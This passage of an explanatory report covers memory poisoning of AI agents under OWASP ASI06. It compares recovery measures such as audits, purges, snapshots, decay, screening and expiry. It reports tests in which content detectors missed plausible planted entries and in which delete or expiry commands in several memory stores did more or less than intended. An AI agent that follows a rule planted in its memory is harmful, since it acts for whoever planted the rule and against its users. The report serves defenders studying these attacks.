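Companies that sell memory and security products fill the gap in their own summaries of ASI06. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* (2026) lists the recovery steps as an audit, a purge and a return to a snapshot. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* adds the decay of unverified entries. OWASP's reference software for the entry instead screens every read and write, and can allow, redact, quarantine or block the content, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*. When the developer of memorywire used its content detectors to clean up a store that was already poisoned, they scored 0.036, on a scale where doing nothing scores zero. The detectors look for signs of injection and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible statements.

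RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging memory once it is no longer needed. Disabling memory for a session with untrusted material would stop the agent from saving a planted rule, but also from saving anything useful.

Copilot Memory's entries and Amazon Bedrock's session summaries expire after a set time, while Claude Code's notes do not. Mem0's *AI Memory Security* recommends time limits as one of several defences. The tests with revoked policies showed that Mem0 can enforce them, but only for entries with an end date. It did not detect from ordinary text that a policy had been replaced.

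A delete or expiry command may also do less or more than its name suggests. When *memorywire* connected five memory stores to one set of commands, deleting a single entry from Cognee had no effect, because Cognee's public interface does not expose the identifier that deletion requires. In Mem0, Letta and Cognee, an expiry command with no conditions applied to every entry. An owner can first test the command on a harmless entry in a separate store, then check in a new session that only that entry is gone.
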